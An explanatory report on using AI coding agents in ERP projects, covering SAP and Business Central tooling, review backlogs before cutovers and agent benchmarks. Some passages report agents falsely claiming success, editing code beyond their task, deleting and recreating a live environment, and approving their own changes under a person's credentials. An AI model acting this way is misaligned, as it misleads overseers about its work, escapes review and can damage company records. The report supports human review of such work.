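# AI coding agents in large ERP integration projects: testing, review and unreviewed changes

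## ERP systems, integration code and coding agents

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is the shared software in which a company keeps its finance, purchasing, stock, sales and payroll records. Examples include SAP S/4HANA, Oracle Fusion, Dynamics 365 and Odoo. An ERP system has to exchange data with banks, warehouses, web shops and tax offices, and the companies that use it, or their contractors, write much of the integration code for this. Since about 2025, coding agents have helped them write it. These are AI systems that read a code base, write and run code, and revise their work based on the results, with little human input. An agent can finish a piece of code long before anyone has time to read it, and in an ERP project that code may pay suppliers or post invoices.

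### One sales order

An ERP system consists of modules, roughly one per department, that share a single database. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) report in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* that more than 3.8 million companies run an ERP system. They chose one for their experiments because its modules depend on each other.

A single order is enough to see the dependence. Suppose a furniture maker sells 40 chairs at $300 each, and each chair cost $200 to make. Leaving tax aside, the order produces these records:

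| Event | Stock | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters the sales order | The system reserves 40 chairs | No entry |
| The warehouse ships the chairs | Stock falls by 40 | Inventory falls by $8,000, cost of sales rises by $8,000 |
| The accounts department sends the invoice | No change | The customer's debt rises by $12,000, revenue rises by $12,000 |
| The customer pays | No change | Cash rises by $12,000, the customer's debt falls to zero |

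An ERP system derives ledger entries automatically from the order and from settings such as which account belongs to which group of products. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that an early mistake spreads to everything after it. Suppose a customer orders ten boxes of chairs from a web shop, with four chairs in each box. The connecting program passes on the number 10, and the ERP system records it as ten chairs. Ten is a valid quantity, so the warehouse ships ten chairs, the invoice comes to $3,000, and the books balance, but the customer is thirty chairs short. ERP systems have validation rules, but as Ivanov and colleagues point out, these cover only a minority of the business logic. Whoever operates the system or writes code for it is responsible for the rest.

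### What an integration project builds

Most ERP projects mix four kinds of work. Configuration means choosing settings in the standard product, such as tax codes, accounts and payment terms. Custom code is code that the customer or its contractors add to that product. An interface is a program that passes data between the ERP system and another system, like the web-shop program above. Data migration copies customers, open orders and stock balances from the old system into the new one. After each load, the team does a reconciliation, comparing counts and totals in the two systems to find records that are missing, duplicated or wrong.

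Custom code in SAP systems is mostly written in ABAP, SAP's own programming language, which turned 40 in 2023. Sonja Liénard, who heads SAP's ABAP platform, said in an interview published by SAP that there were about five million registered ABAP developers, about two million of them active. SAP's older product, ECC, and its successor, S/4HANA, both run on this platform, so a company that moves from ECC to S/4HANA tends to bring a large amount of its own ABAP code, some of it decades old. The business rules in that code may not be written down anywhere else.

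Teams normally build changes in a development system, try them in a test system, and only then move them to production, the system the business runs on. Each test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result. The oracle can be a specification or the old system's output for the same input. For the chair order, a tester might enter it in the old and new systems and compare the ledger entries.

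What travels along this path is a change, a set of edits submitted together. It takes two common forms:

- On GitHub and similar platforms, which store code with the version-control program Git, a change is a pull request. The developer makes the edits on a separate branch and proposes to merge them, that is, to add them to the shared code base. The platform shows old and new lines side by side and keeps a record of comments and approvals.
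- In SAP a change travels in a transport. The developer assigns each edited object to it, whether that object is a program, a table or a setting. Releasing the transport closes it and exports its contents, and an administrator or a scheduled job then imports them into the test system and later into production.

The difference matters for review, which is the examination of a change by a person or program other than its author. A pull request shows the edits to a reader before the merge, but a transport on its own only moves changes between systems, so companies add a review step themselves, with release checks or an approval workflow. Git can also generate a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, almost automatically, whereas an ABAP developer usually has to restore the old version and send it through in a new transport.

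The project ends in a cutover, the planned switch from the old system to the new one. Staff stop entering data in the old system, export the final balances, load and reconcile them, turn on the interfaces and let users in, typically over one weekend. Finance departments like that weekend to fall at the end of a month, quarter or year, when they close the books anyway, so a team that misses its date may wait months for the next suitable one. The bank and the warehouse operator have scheduled their side of the switch for the original weekend, the contractors have other bookings, and the licence or maintenance contract for the old system may be about to run out. Migrated data also goes stale, so a new date means more rehearsals. It is therefore usually easier to cut a feature or some testing than to move the date.

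### The agent's loop

Unlike a chat assistant, which stops after answering a question, a coding agent works in a loop. It reads the request and the relevant files, writes code, runs it, reads the output and error messages, and revises until it judges the task complete. Ivanov and colleagues contrast this with the more usual design for AI agents, in which developers define a fixed list of tools in advance. A banking agent, for example, might have one tool to read a balance and another to transfer money, each with built-in limits. A coding agent writes its own tools as it goes, which makes it far more versatile but also means that nobody has built limits into those tools beforehand.

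Their experiment suggests how little an agent needs to work with an ERP system. They built a fictional company in Odoo and gave the agent a command line, database credentials, a folder for temporary files and rough examples of five of Odoo's data models. It had no full documentation and had to work out the rest by querying the system. It still scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or picking the cheapest vendor. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model well behind the current ones.

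In this loop, the agent relies on feedback from the ERP system to correct its mistakes. In Odoo, a wrong field name raises an error, which the agent then fixes, but an order that breaks the company's margin policy does not. Ivanov and colleagues found that the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Newer models presumably get more of these tasks right, but the ERP system still determines which mistakes trigger an error message.

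### Two routes to ERP code

How an agent accesses code depends on where the code is stored. Much of it is in ordinary files, such as Odoo modules, programs that run interfaces outside the ERP system, and web applications that companies build around SAP. An agent can use Git to work on these files, as any developer would. In November 2025, SAP announced software that lets Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and other agents work with its SAP Build development tools in this way (SAP, 2025).

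An SAP employee who posts as ladenaw, from the company's research group in Munich, has described how a team can automate the Git route. Someone assigns a ticket to an agent instead of a colleague, and the agent runs on a server, works on its own branch and opens a pull request. In the simpler setup, a person starts the agent by mentioning its name in a comment. In the other, any GitHub event can start it, such as a new pull request, a failed test or a timer, and no person needs to be involved until there is something to review. Ladenaw writes that agents still make mistakes and sometimes edit code beyond their task, so developers must read the pull requests thoroughly, and a team's capacity for review now limits how fast it can work.

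ABAP is different because its source code is stored in the SAP system's own database. Tools can copy the code into Git, but a live connection to a development system is more direct. On June 4, 2026, SAP announced in its developer news (qmacro, 2026) the first version of its ABAP development tools for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. The tools give agents such a connection through a built-in server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents call external tools. In SAP's tutorial, a developer installs the extension, enters a system's address and logs on, and the system's code packages then appear as folders in the editor. The first version concentrated on ABAP Cloud, the restricted modern form of the language, which leaves out much of the old custom code that a migration project has to deal with. SAP planned to add classic ABAP during the year.

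The most detailed account of what an agent can do over this connection is a June 2026 comparison from a competitor, the open-source ABAP MCP server ARC-1. It is based on SAP's documentation and a test of SAP's server, and it lists 20 tools in that server. An agent can use them to create a new object, activate it (the step that makes ABAP code runnable), run unit tests and SAP's automatic code checks, and create a transport. No tool edits the source of an existing object, so the agent does that through the editor. No tool releases a transport either, so a person or another program has to do that before the change can leave the development system.

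SAP's statements about the status of the ABAP MCP server seem inconsistent. In an interview on SAP's news site, Liénard said it had been generally available since the second quarter of 2026. The ARC-1 comparison quotes SAP material that calls the server experimental and "not intended for productive use", and notes that it is off by default. Liénard may have meant that anyone can now install it, while the warning may be about support. SAP's developer keynote at the TechEd conference in October 2026 used the server with Claude Code, a combination that has been possible since version 1.2.0, according to Software Heroes' *SAP Teched 2026* (2026). Project teams may want to check how SAP labels the version they install.

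SAP's server runs on the developer's computer and reuses the developer's logon, so the agent can use its tools to do whatever SAP authorizes that developer to do. ARC-1 instead runs as one central server that logs every call and is read-only until an administrator permits writing. The sports retailer Decathlon uses it in read-only mode. *SmartQE × ARC-1 at Decathlon* (Ringot, 2026) describes how a testing agent there reads the real ABAP code and data to write test cases, whereas testers had often relied on documentation. An administrator can also give agents much wider access, up to releasing transports.

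Central servers can also keep the link to a person. In *ARC-1 behind SAP's MCP Gateway, a step toward the North Star architecture*, Zeis (2026) read an ABAP class through ARC-1 and SAP's MCP Gateway, and found the request in the SAP system under Zeis's own user name. This is useful for access control because the agent cannot exceed the person's rights. But if an agent writes code under a developer's user name, the name in the SAP system's change history does not show whether the developer or the agent wrote it.

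Third-party connections also carry some contractual risk. According to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, SAP's 2026 policy on programming interfaces restricts automated use, including by AI tools that generate or sequence calls. SAP's slides on the policy (2026) cite "shadow agents" that bypass security controls as one reason for it. According to ARC-1's own documentation, SAP has never officially confirmed that outside tools may use the interface ARC-1 depends on.

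### Unreviewed changes

Liénard acknowledges that AI can write plausible code with subtle errors, and SAP responds by combining testing by agents with review by people. Each customer's project decides whether to do the same. An unreviewed change is one that was merged or released without examination by any person other than its author, even if an approval is on record. An approval is the recorded decision that a change may go ahead.

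If an agent writes the code and the developer who set the task reads all of it, the change counts as reviewed, because a person other than the author has examined it. It may still break separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both make and approve a change, because auditors are likely to treat the developer as the person who made it. If only a second AI system has read the code, its review may be useful, but the change remains unreviewed because no person has examined it.

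Changes go unreviewed in three ways, each of which leaves different traces. In the simplest, nobody approves the change. A developer merges directly into the shared code base because the repository does not require approval, or releases a transport that moves to production with the next scheduled import. An agent with the right permissions can do either. These cases are fairly easy to find afterwards, because a simple query can list the changes that have no approval.

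Approvals given without reading the code are much harder to find, because on record they look the same as careful ones. The evidence is usually indirect, such as an approval given forty seconds after a two-thousand-line change was submitted, or a reviewer who approved thirty changes in an afternoon without commenting on any. Neither proves that the reviewer didn't read the code, since they may have gone through it earlier at the author's desk.

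The last way is for an agent to submit the approval. A team can allow this deliberately by letting an AI reviewer's verdict satisfy the approval rule. It can also happen because an agent working with a person's credentials treats the approval as one more step in its task. The sample configuration in ladenaw's article gives the agent write access to code, issues and pull requests, and the repository's other settings determine whether it can also approve pull requests. If the agent has its own account, the record shows that a program approved the change. Otherwise the record names a person who may never have opened it, and if that person is a colleague of the developer, the approval will appear to satisfy separation of duties.

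## How deadlines lead teams to hand over more changes than they can review

A project team that has fallen behind before a cutover can start more agents the same afternoon, but it can't add reviewers that quickly. Someone reviewing a change to an invoice interface has to know the code, the company's pricing rules and roughly what the old system did. The few people who know all three tend to be busy already, answering questions from testers and the finance department. The team therefore has more finished changes to review in about the same number of hours.

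### From the written task to the returned change

A developer who wants an agent to fix the web shop's connecting program, which passes on ten boxes of chairs as ten chairs, first has to write the task. An agent will return code for "Correct the quantities from the web shop", but it has to guess whether the price is per box or per chair, whether returns use the same field, and what should happen to orders already in the system. A better task states the rule, adds two or three sample orders with the correct result, and names the programs the agent should leave alone. The sample orders serve as a small test oracle for both the agent and the reviewer. Most of the work in writing such a task is finding out what the rule is, often by asking someone in sales, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip that. If they do, the reviewer has to work out the rule from the code or ask sales.

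The developer also decides what the agent can see and do. For the web-shop fix, it needs the interface specification, the team's coding rules, a development system with realistic data, and permission to edit one program and read the product records. With wider permissions, the agent stops less often to ask for access, but it can also do more damage. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, cites a *Financial Times* report about Amazon's cloud division, where engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes in December 2025. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a cost calculator that customers use was down for 13 hours. Orosz thinks an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions.

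While the agent works, the developer can start a second or third session on other tasks. With Git, each session gets its own branch and folder, so the agents don't change each other's files and conflicts appear only at the merge. But an ABAP development system normally holds one shared copy of each program. Two agents that need the same program interfere with each other, and a half-finished edit from one session can make the tests in another fail. Giving each session a separate package of code helps.

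Parallel agents can produce changes faster than a developer can read them. Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to write a task and an agent needs 40 minutes to complete it. The developer can start a new session every 10 minutes, which keeps four agents busy and produces six changes an hour. If the developer also reads each change for 30 minutes, each one takes 40 minutes of the developer's time. The agent needs the same 40 minutes, so a single agent keeps the developer fully occupied. The other three agents add output only if the developer stops reading every change in full.

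The agent returns a set of edits, usually with a summary and some test results. The summary helps the developer find their way around the edits, but the agent wrote it, and the agent that Ivanov and colleagues tested reported success almost every time. The developer still has to compare the edits with the rule and check that the tests cover it. The developer can then send the change back, ask a colleague to review it, or merge it if the permissions allow. Spotify has had bottlenecks in handling pull requests from Honk, an in-house agent that carries out code migrations across thousands of repositories (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026, *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*).

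### What ERP teams hand over first

Converting old custom code is an obvious candidate for agents because there is a lot of it, much of the work is repetitive, and SAP already has a tool that finds the places to change. The tool, the ABAP test cockpit, checks custom programs against a list of things that no longer work in S/4HANA. In one example from SAP, the cockpit flags a program that deletes records from the table FAGLFLEXA05. According to SAP's AI assistant, Joule, this appears to be a table of general ledger line items affected by S/4HANA's simplified finance model. A developer has to replace the deletion with something the new system supports and find out why the old program was deleting ledger items.

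Part of this work was automated before agents arrived. SAP recommended that customers first exclude unused code from the move, then run the readiness checks and apply "quick fixes", prewritten replacements for code with known problems, to many findings at once. Slides from ABAPConf, a conference for ABAP developers, describe the use of quick fixes in a conversion project planned for 2021 to 2023. The team ran them in a converted sandbox system, on at most one package at a time, and only for findings that came with a recommended fix.

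SAP's custom code migration agent removes much of that step-by-step handling. It became generally available in the second quarter of 2026, according to SAP's release notes. The agent runs the readiness checks across entire packages, sorts the findings, and gives each quick fix or AI-written change a confidence score. It applies high-confidence fixes automatically and adds lower-confidence ones to the code as comments for a developer to review. It records all its updates in transports.

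Earlier in 2026, Liénard had promised in an interview with SAP that AI would not generate or integrate solutions "unilaterally or unchecked", and that people would always have the last word. The agent can meet that promise if somebody reads the transport before releasing it. But an automatic fix stays in the program even if nobody reviews it, unlike a fix proposed in a comment, which a developer has to apply. SAP's release notes give no error rate for the high-confidence fixes, so a project team would have to estimate one by checking a sample. If the agent applies 2,400 fixes overnight and a developer needs five minutes to read each one, checking them all would take 200 hours.

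SAP plans to offer AI tools for interfaces, configuration and testing next. In plans published for its Sapphire conference in May, SAP (2026) described an agent for customers moving off its older integration software, PI/PO. The agent would generate scripts to replace custom Java code that translates messages between systems' formats. SAP also planned to let Joule generate new integration flows, and to offer assistants that apply standard configurations and automate testing. It planned to release all of these in the third quarter of 2026 or later. By November, SAP still seemed to be focused on old code. Software Heroes' *DSAG Future Day and WG Meeting* (2026), a developer's report from a meeting of the German-speaking SAP user group, lists three agents as SAP's current priority: one for custom code migration, one for "clean core" (keeping custom code separate from the standard product) and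 one for modernization.

The efficiency figures for these tools are targets or vendor estimates. SAP says its agent-led tooling can reduce migration effort by more than 35%. Kirkpatrick (2026) reports in *Will Usage-Based Pricing Broaden Agentic ABAP Development?* that SAP is aiming to make custom code work 40% more efficient and cut migration costs by up to 30%. SAP states in its release notes that their benefit figures are estimates and that actual results may vary.

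These numbers can cause trouble when they go into a project plan before anyone has achieved them. Suppose a plan allows 1,000 working days for custom code and a manager applies the 40%. The allowance could fall to 600 days if 40% means less time, or to about 714 if it means more output per day. If the agent saves time on writing but not on review, the team will probably make up the missing days by shortening review, because review is the last task scheduled before the cutover.

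### A company that ordered twice the output

Pressure to use agents also comes from management. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that performance reviews there now consider each engineer's AI usage, and that low usage combined with low impact marks someone as a poor performer. At Uber, engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month produce 52% more pull requests than others, but Orosz notes that the company's account did not mention quality.

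*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how such pressure affects review. It examines a mid-sized company whose online platform helps businesses support their customers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study draws on company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

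He and his colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences, "staggered" because people adopted at different times. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were far more productive than the rest even before they took up AI. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

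The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Heavy users gained the most, while light users gained nothing. Across the company, output per developer reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level in the tenth month. The increase beyond 1.5 times occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

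Developers did not get there by chopping their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change became larger. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The table shows how output and review changed together:

| Measure | Before the order took effect | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
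| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also grew, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

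The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work in total. But the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. These figures are rough because the baselines may not cover exactly the same months.

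Not all of those 99 were strictly unreviewed. He and colleagues counted a human review only if it came from someone other than the developer who opened the pull request, so a developer's own careful reading of everything an agent had written would not count. On the other hand, some of the silent approvals probably came from people who had barely looked at the changes.

According to He and colleagues, the time within which 90% of the company's merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025. It then fell because fewer changes received written human comments, and late in the period the company had begun to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers still hadn't caught up, since the same measure for changes that received a written human comment rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Changes that the company had labelled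 as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so a smaller share of changes was reverted. For example, a developer who used to have 5 reverts among 250 changes would now have 7 among 450, or 1.6% instead of 2%. That is still 40% more work for whoever has to undo the changes, and in ABAP most of it is manual. The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Bug fixes followed these changes within two weeks more often, but so did new features, by about the same amount.

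This may not fully apply to ERP projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was not statistically significant. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, so it is younger than much of the custom ABAP in a typical migration. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. An ERP team whose developers direct agents through old code one task at a time may therefore see a smaller increase in changes, but also save less time than planned. Mass conversion is different because SAP's agent works through old code a package at a time.

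He and colleagues studied only one company, and an unusually favourable one, so they regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. They also acknowledge that developers were not randomly assigned to use AI and that they had no data from the company's issue tracker. Their quality measures, reverts and quick follow-up fixes, are coarse and miss unnoticed defects, production incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. If an interface bug caused a shipment of ten chairs instead of forty, it would not count against quality in these figures until somebody traced the complaint to the code and fixed the bug.

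The study also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Automated reviewers arrived at about the same time as the extra volume, so people may have approved more changes without comment because they were short of time, because they trusted the AI reviewer, or both. A target twelve months away is also milder pressure than a fixed cutover weekend. The ABAPConf slides give a small first-hand example of an ERP project under pressure, though from before coding agents. While preparing for the conversion, the team found many old transports that nobody had released. The reasons the presenter listed include owners who had left the company and "We need it, but I don't have time to test".

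### The queue before a cutover

Suppose an ERP project has four reviewers, each of whom can spend five hours a day on review, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Together they can review 40 changes a day. If developers and their agents submit 60, the queue grows by 20 a day, and after 15 working days 300 changes are waiting. A change submitted then will wait seven and a half working days for review. To give all 60 daily changes a proper review, the team would need six reviewers.

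This example is fairly optimistic. If one change in five goes back to its author and then needs another 15 minutes of review, the average review time rises to 33 minutes, capacity drops to about 36 changes a day, and the queue after 15 days is around 355. Larger changes, like those He and colleagues observed, would presumably also take longer to review. The 200 hours of reading from the overnight code conversion alone would occupy all four reviewers for ten working days.

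With the cutover approaching and 300 changes waiting for review, the team can delay the cutover, review every change less thoroughly, review only selected changes, or release whatever it hasn't reviewed by then.

Delaying the cutover lets the team keep its standard of review. If the agents stop, the reviewers can clear the queue in seven and a half working days, but if the next suitable cutover date is a month away, the project has to wait the full month. It is better to stop the agents earlier and avoid the delay. If the team accepts new changes for only the first ten days, it receives 600, and the reviewers finish the last of them on day fifteen. The team then goes without the other 300 changes, so the project manager has to tell some departments that their features will come after the cutover, which is easier to do on day one than on day fifteen.

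Thinner review means 20 minutes per change instead of 30, which is just enough to get through all 60 each day. If the first ten minutes go on understanding what the change is for, the time left for the code falls by half, from 20 minutes to 10. A change to a payment run loses as much review time as a change to the wording of a label, and nobody can see the difference from the approval records. Reviewers at the company in the study drifted roughly this way without anyone announcing it.

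Selective review concentrates reviewers' time on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. If 20 of the 60 daily changes can post to the ledger, pay a supplier or alter stock, and reviewers spend 45 minutes on each, those changes take 15 of the reviewers' 20 hours. In the remaining five hours they can properly review ten of the other 40 changes, so 30 a day go out unread.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This seems the most sensible of the four choices when the deadline can't move, provided the team sorts the changes well. Sorting can easily go wrong, because the change that confuses boxes with chairs might look like a harmless adjustment to one field in a web-shop program. SAP's confidence scores don't solve this, because they measure how likely a fix is to be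 right, and a team also needs to know what happens if it is wrong.

A team can also sort changes by author. According to the *Financial Times* report that Orosz cites, Amazon required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues after a series of outages in its online shop, some of them linked to AI-assisted changes. This gives more work to senior engineers, who have the least time to spare. If only one of the four reviewers in the example is senior, the team can approve ten such changes a day.

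Releasing the rest without review keeps both the date and the features. All 300 changes go live on the cutover weekend, perhaps after an automated review, and the first person to examine some of them will be whoever investigates a wrong delivery or a missing payment. A team that does this can at least keep a list of the changes nobody has read, which takes almost no effort, so that reviewers can work through them after the cutover. The reading still takes seven and a half days, and the interfaces are sending real orders in the meantime.

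## The errors coding agents make in ERP work

Coding agents have become good at fixing errors that trigger an error message, so a growing share of the remaining errors produce no message. An agent can fix a misspelled field name within seconds because the ERP system reports it. But if the agent books a web shop's shipping fees to the wrong revenue account, the system accepts the entries and the ledger still balances, so an accountant may only notice the mistake weeks later.

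### Reported errors and silent errors

A reported error is one that a compiler or the ERP system flags, such as a syntax error, a value of the wrong type or a call to an object that doesn't exist. CentralGauge's *anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6*, a page of mistakes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made in Microsoft's ERP language AL, includes a typical example. The model had to write code that runs whenever someone creates a new item. It attached the code to an event called OnAfterInsert, but the correct name is OnAfterInsertEvent, so the compiler rejected the program with a numbered error message. An agent that sees the message can look up the right name.

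A silent error is one that the system accepts. The code runs and the records it creates are valid, but they are wrong for the business. The table shows five mistakes an agent could make at the furniture maker:

| Mistake | What the system does | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled field name | Refuses to run the code | The agent, within seconds |
| No handling for orders without a delivery date | Stops at the first such order | The agent, if its test data include one; otherwise whoever looks after the interface |
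| Shipping fees booked as furniture revenue | Books them, and the ledger balances | An accountant, perhaps at month end |
| Ten boxes recorded as ten chairs | Ships ten chairs | The customer |
| A payroll report without an authorization check | Shows every salary to anyone who can start the report | Possibly nobody |

A missing authorization check is easy to overlook in ABAP. An ordinary database query returns all matching rows whatever the user's rights, so the developer has to write the check into the program. Without it, a salary report runs normally and shows the data to anyone who opens it. Testers often have wide permissions and would see the same salaries with or without the check.

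The agent's loop of running and fixing code leaves silent errors as a larger share of those that remain. Suppose the first draft of an interface contains 15 reported errors and 5 silent ones. The agent runs the code, fixes 14 of the reported errors and happens to fix one silent error. Only 5 of the 20 errors are left, but 4 of them are silent. The reviewer also loses a clue, because sloppy syntax used to be a sign that the author hadn't thought hard about the rest.

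Reported errors can still do damage in production. An interface that stops on the night of the cutover holds up every order behind it, but people know it has stopped and can usually fix the code and resend the waiting orders. An interface with a silent error keeps processing orders. If it handles 200 orders a day and somebody notices the error after 15 working days, the team has to correct one line of code and check up to 3,000 orders.

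### Compiler feedback and ABAP in 2025

An experiment with ABAP shows how much error messages can contribute to an agent's success. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in August and September 2025, all now several generations old. Each model tried 180 tasks ten times each. Of these tasks, 164 were adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises, and only 16 involved SAP database tables.

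The procedure resembled a simple agent loop. A script sent the task to the model and tried to create an ABAP class from the answer in a standard SAP test system. The system checked, in order, whether the class could be created, whether its syntax was correct, and whether the program passed its unit tests. If a check failed, the script sent the error message back to the model with a request for a corrected version, up to five times.

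GPT-5 solved 19.3% of tasks at the first attempt and 77.1% after five rounds of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 started higher, at 24.1%, but finished a few points lower than GPT-5. Llama 3.3, a smaller open model, produced nothing usable at first and reached 20.8%. Success rates were still rising in the fifth round, so more rounds would probably have helped a little more.

About 85% of GPT-5's failed attempts failed the syntax check, and the other 15% failed the unit tests. These percentages don't measure how often its logic was wrong, because a program reached the unit tests only after passing the syntax check. A syntax error could therefore hide a wrong calculation in the same program until a later round.

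Each task also came with unit tests that formed a complete test oracle, which an ERP project may not have. Wrong results that would otherwise have been silent therefore produced a message, just as a missing full stop did. Wallraven and colleagues did not measure how well the models would have done with the compiler alone, which is closer to the situation of an agent whose task contains no sample orders.

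After five rounds, each of the two best models had usually solved a given task in all ten of its runs or in at most one. Wallraven and colleagues think that feedback helps a model fix syntax errors but rarely helps when the model has the logic wrong. If that is right, a developer whose agent has failed twice at the same task should probably rewrite the task or take it over, since a third run is unlikely to go better. However, part of this split may come from the researchers' settings, which made every model except GPT-5 vary its answers very little. They expect that with more variation, more tasks would be solved in only some of the runs.

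The database tasks were the closest to real ERP work. GPT-5 solved them in about 68% of runs, somewhat below its overall rate, and at least one model solved each of the 16. The models as a group had more trouble with the 108 list and array tasks, 19 of which no model ever solved. But 16 database tasks is a small sample, and all 180 tasks asked for a small new class rather than a change to a 20-year-old program with undocumented rules.

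### Newer results from Business Central

More recent evidence comes from Dynamics 365 Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for small and medium-sized companies. Developers extend it in AL, a language that, like ABAP, has few public examples for models to learn from. Microsoft gives this scarcity as one reason it built BC-Bench, a benchmark that uses real bugs from the product.

The *BC-Bench Guide* describes a set of 101 bugs, each with a known correct fix. In one, a user exports two companies to the web-shop platform Shopify, and one of the companies has a different customer to bill. The fields for the buyer and the billing customer should contain data but stay empty. For each bug, the agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has up to an hour to work. The benchmark software then adds tests, compiles everything and runs the tests in a real Business Central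 environment. The bug counts as fixed only if the tests pass.

Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard, as it stood in June 2026, gives results for five runs per bug:

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed in an average run | Bugs fixed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-4.1 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.9% | 45.5% |
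| GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and an AL tool server | 71.3% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 54.5% |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, partly because Microsoft ran some of the tests on different versions of the benchmark. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because it shows how much an agent's results vary between runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fixed about 69 of the 101 bugs in an average run, but only 55 in every run. It missed the other 14 or so at least once. A project normally runs an agent once per task, so a good result in a trial doesn't guarantee one in real use.

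With the AL tool server, Opus 4.6 fixed 55 bugs in all five runs, compared with 46 without it, though each attempt took about a fifth longer. The tools probably give the agent better feedback from the AL environment, which would fit the ABAP results.

BC-Bench is easier than project work in one respect. Someone had already noticed each bug and written down what should have happened, as with the empty Shopify fields, whereas an agent building a new interface gets no description of the mistakes it will make. The scores therefore show how well agents repair errors that people have found and described.

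A developer who blogs about Business Central runs CentralGauge, a benchmark in which models write new AL programs from a description and get a second try if the first one fails. In its May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51 of 64 tasks, effectively a tie with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which each solved 50.

An earlier edition, CentralGauge's *LLM Benchmark Results for Microsoft Dynamics 365 Business Central AL Code* (2026), gives results from February for 15 models on each of 56 tasks. Every model could define a list of priority levels and lay out a simple page. There were nine tasks that no model solved in any run, and several of them look like the work of an integration project: an approval workflow for purchases, a connection to an external payment service, and a table of sales contracts with validation rules.

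A task that no model can solve may be broken, so these failures don't necessarily show that models fail at exactly the work ERP projects need. The *CentralGauge Benchmark Update* reports that eight models all failed 11 tasks in an earlier round because faulty tests, missing files and similar mistakes made success impossible. On another task, the pass rate rose from 31% to 90% after the developer changed the tests to accept several valid solutions. Some of the nine tasks may have similar defects. Project teams' own tests can also reject correct code, and an agent that keeps trying to pass a faulty test may write a wrong program.

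How a benchmark awards points also matters. According to the project page, *CentralGauge AL Code Benchmark for LLMs*, the benchmark gives 50 points for code that compiles and 30 for code that passes the tests. A program that compiles but calculates the wrong total therefore earns at least half the points, although for a finance department it is worse than having no program. The pass rates above avoid this problem.

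Both sets of Business Central results predate the current models. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, has newer results and a stricter standard, but it uses open-source projects instead of ERP code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argue that correct code is now the minimum and that a benchmark should measure whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. In version 1.1, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, an agent works alone on a real issue, and its change must pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by maintainers. These cover correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, clean builds and the project's own conventions.

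Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. So one of the strongest public models still earns only about half the marks on a benchmark that requires mergeable changes. Cognition picks difficult issues, and routine ERP changes are probably easier on average. But ERP changes can also require accounting decisions that open-source work doesn't, such as which account a shipping fee belongs to.

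### The agent that chose "American" vendors by name

The benchmarks so far give a model a programming task. In their Odoo experiment, Ivanov and colleagues instead gave the agent a business request and left it to work out the programming. They wrote 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty and ran them with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

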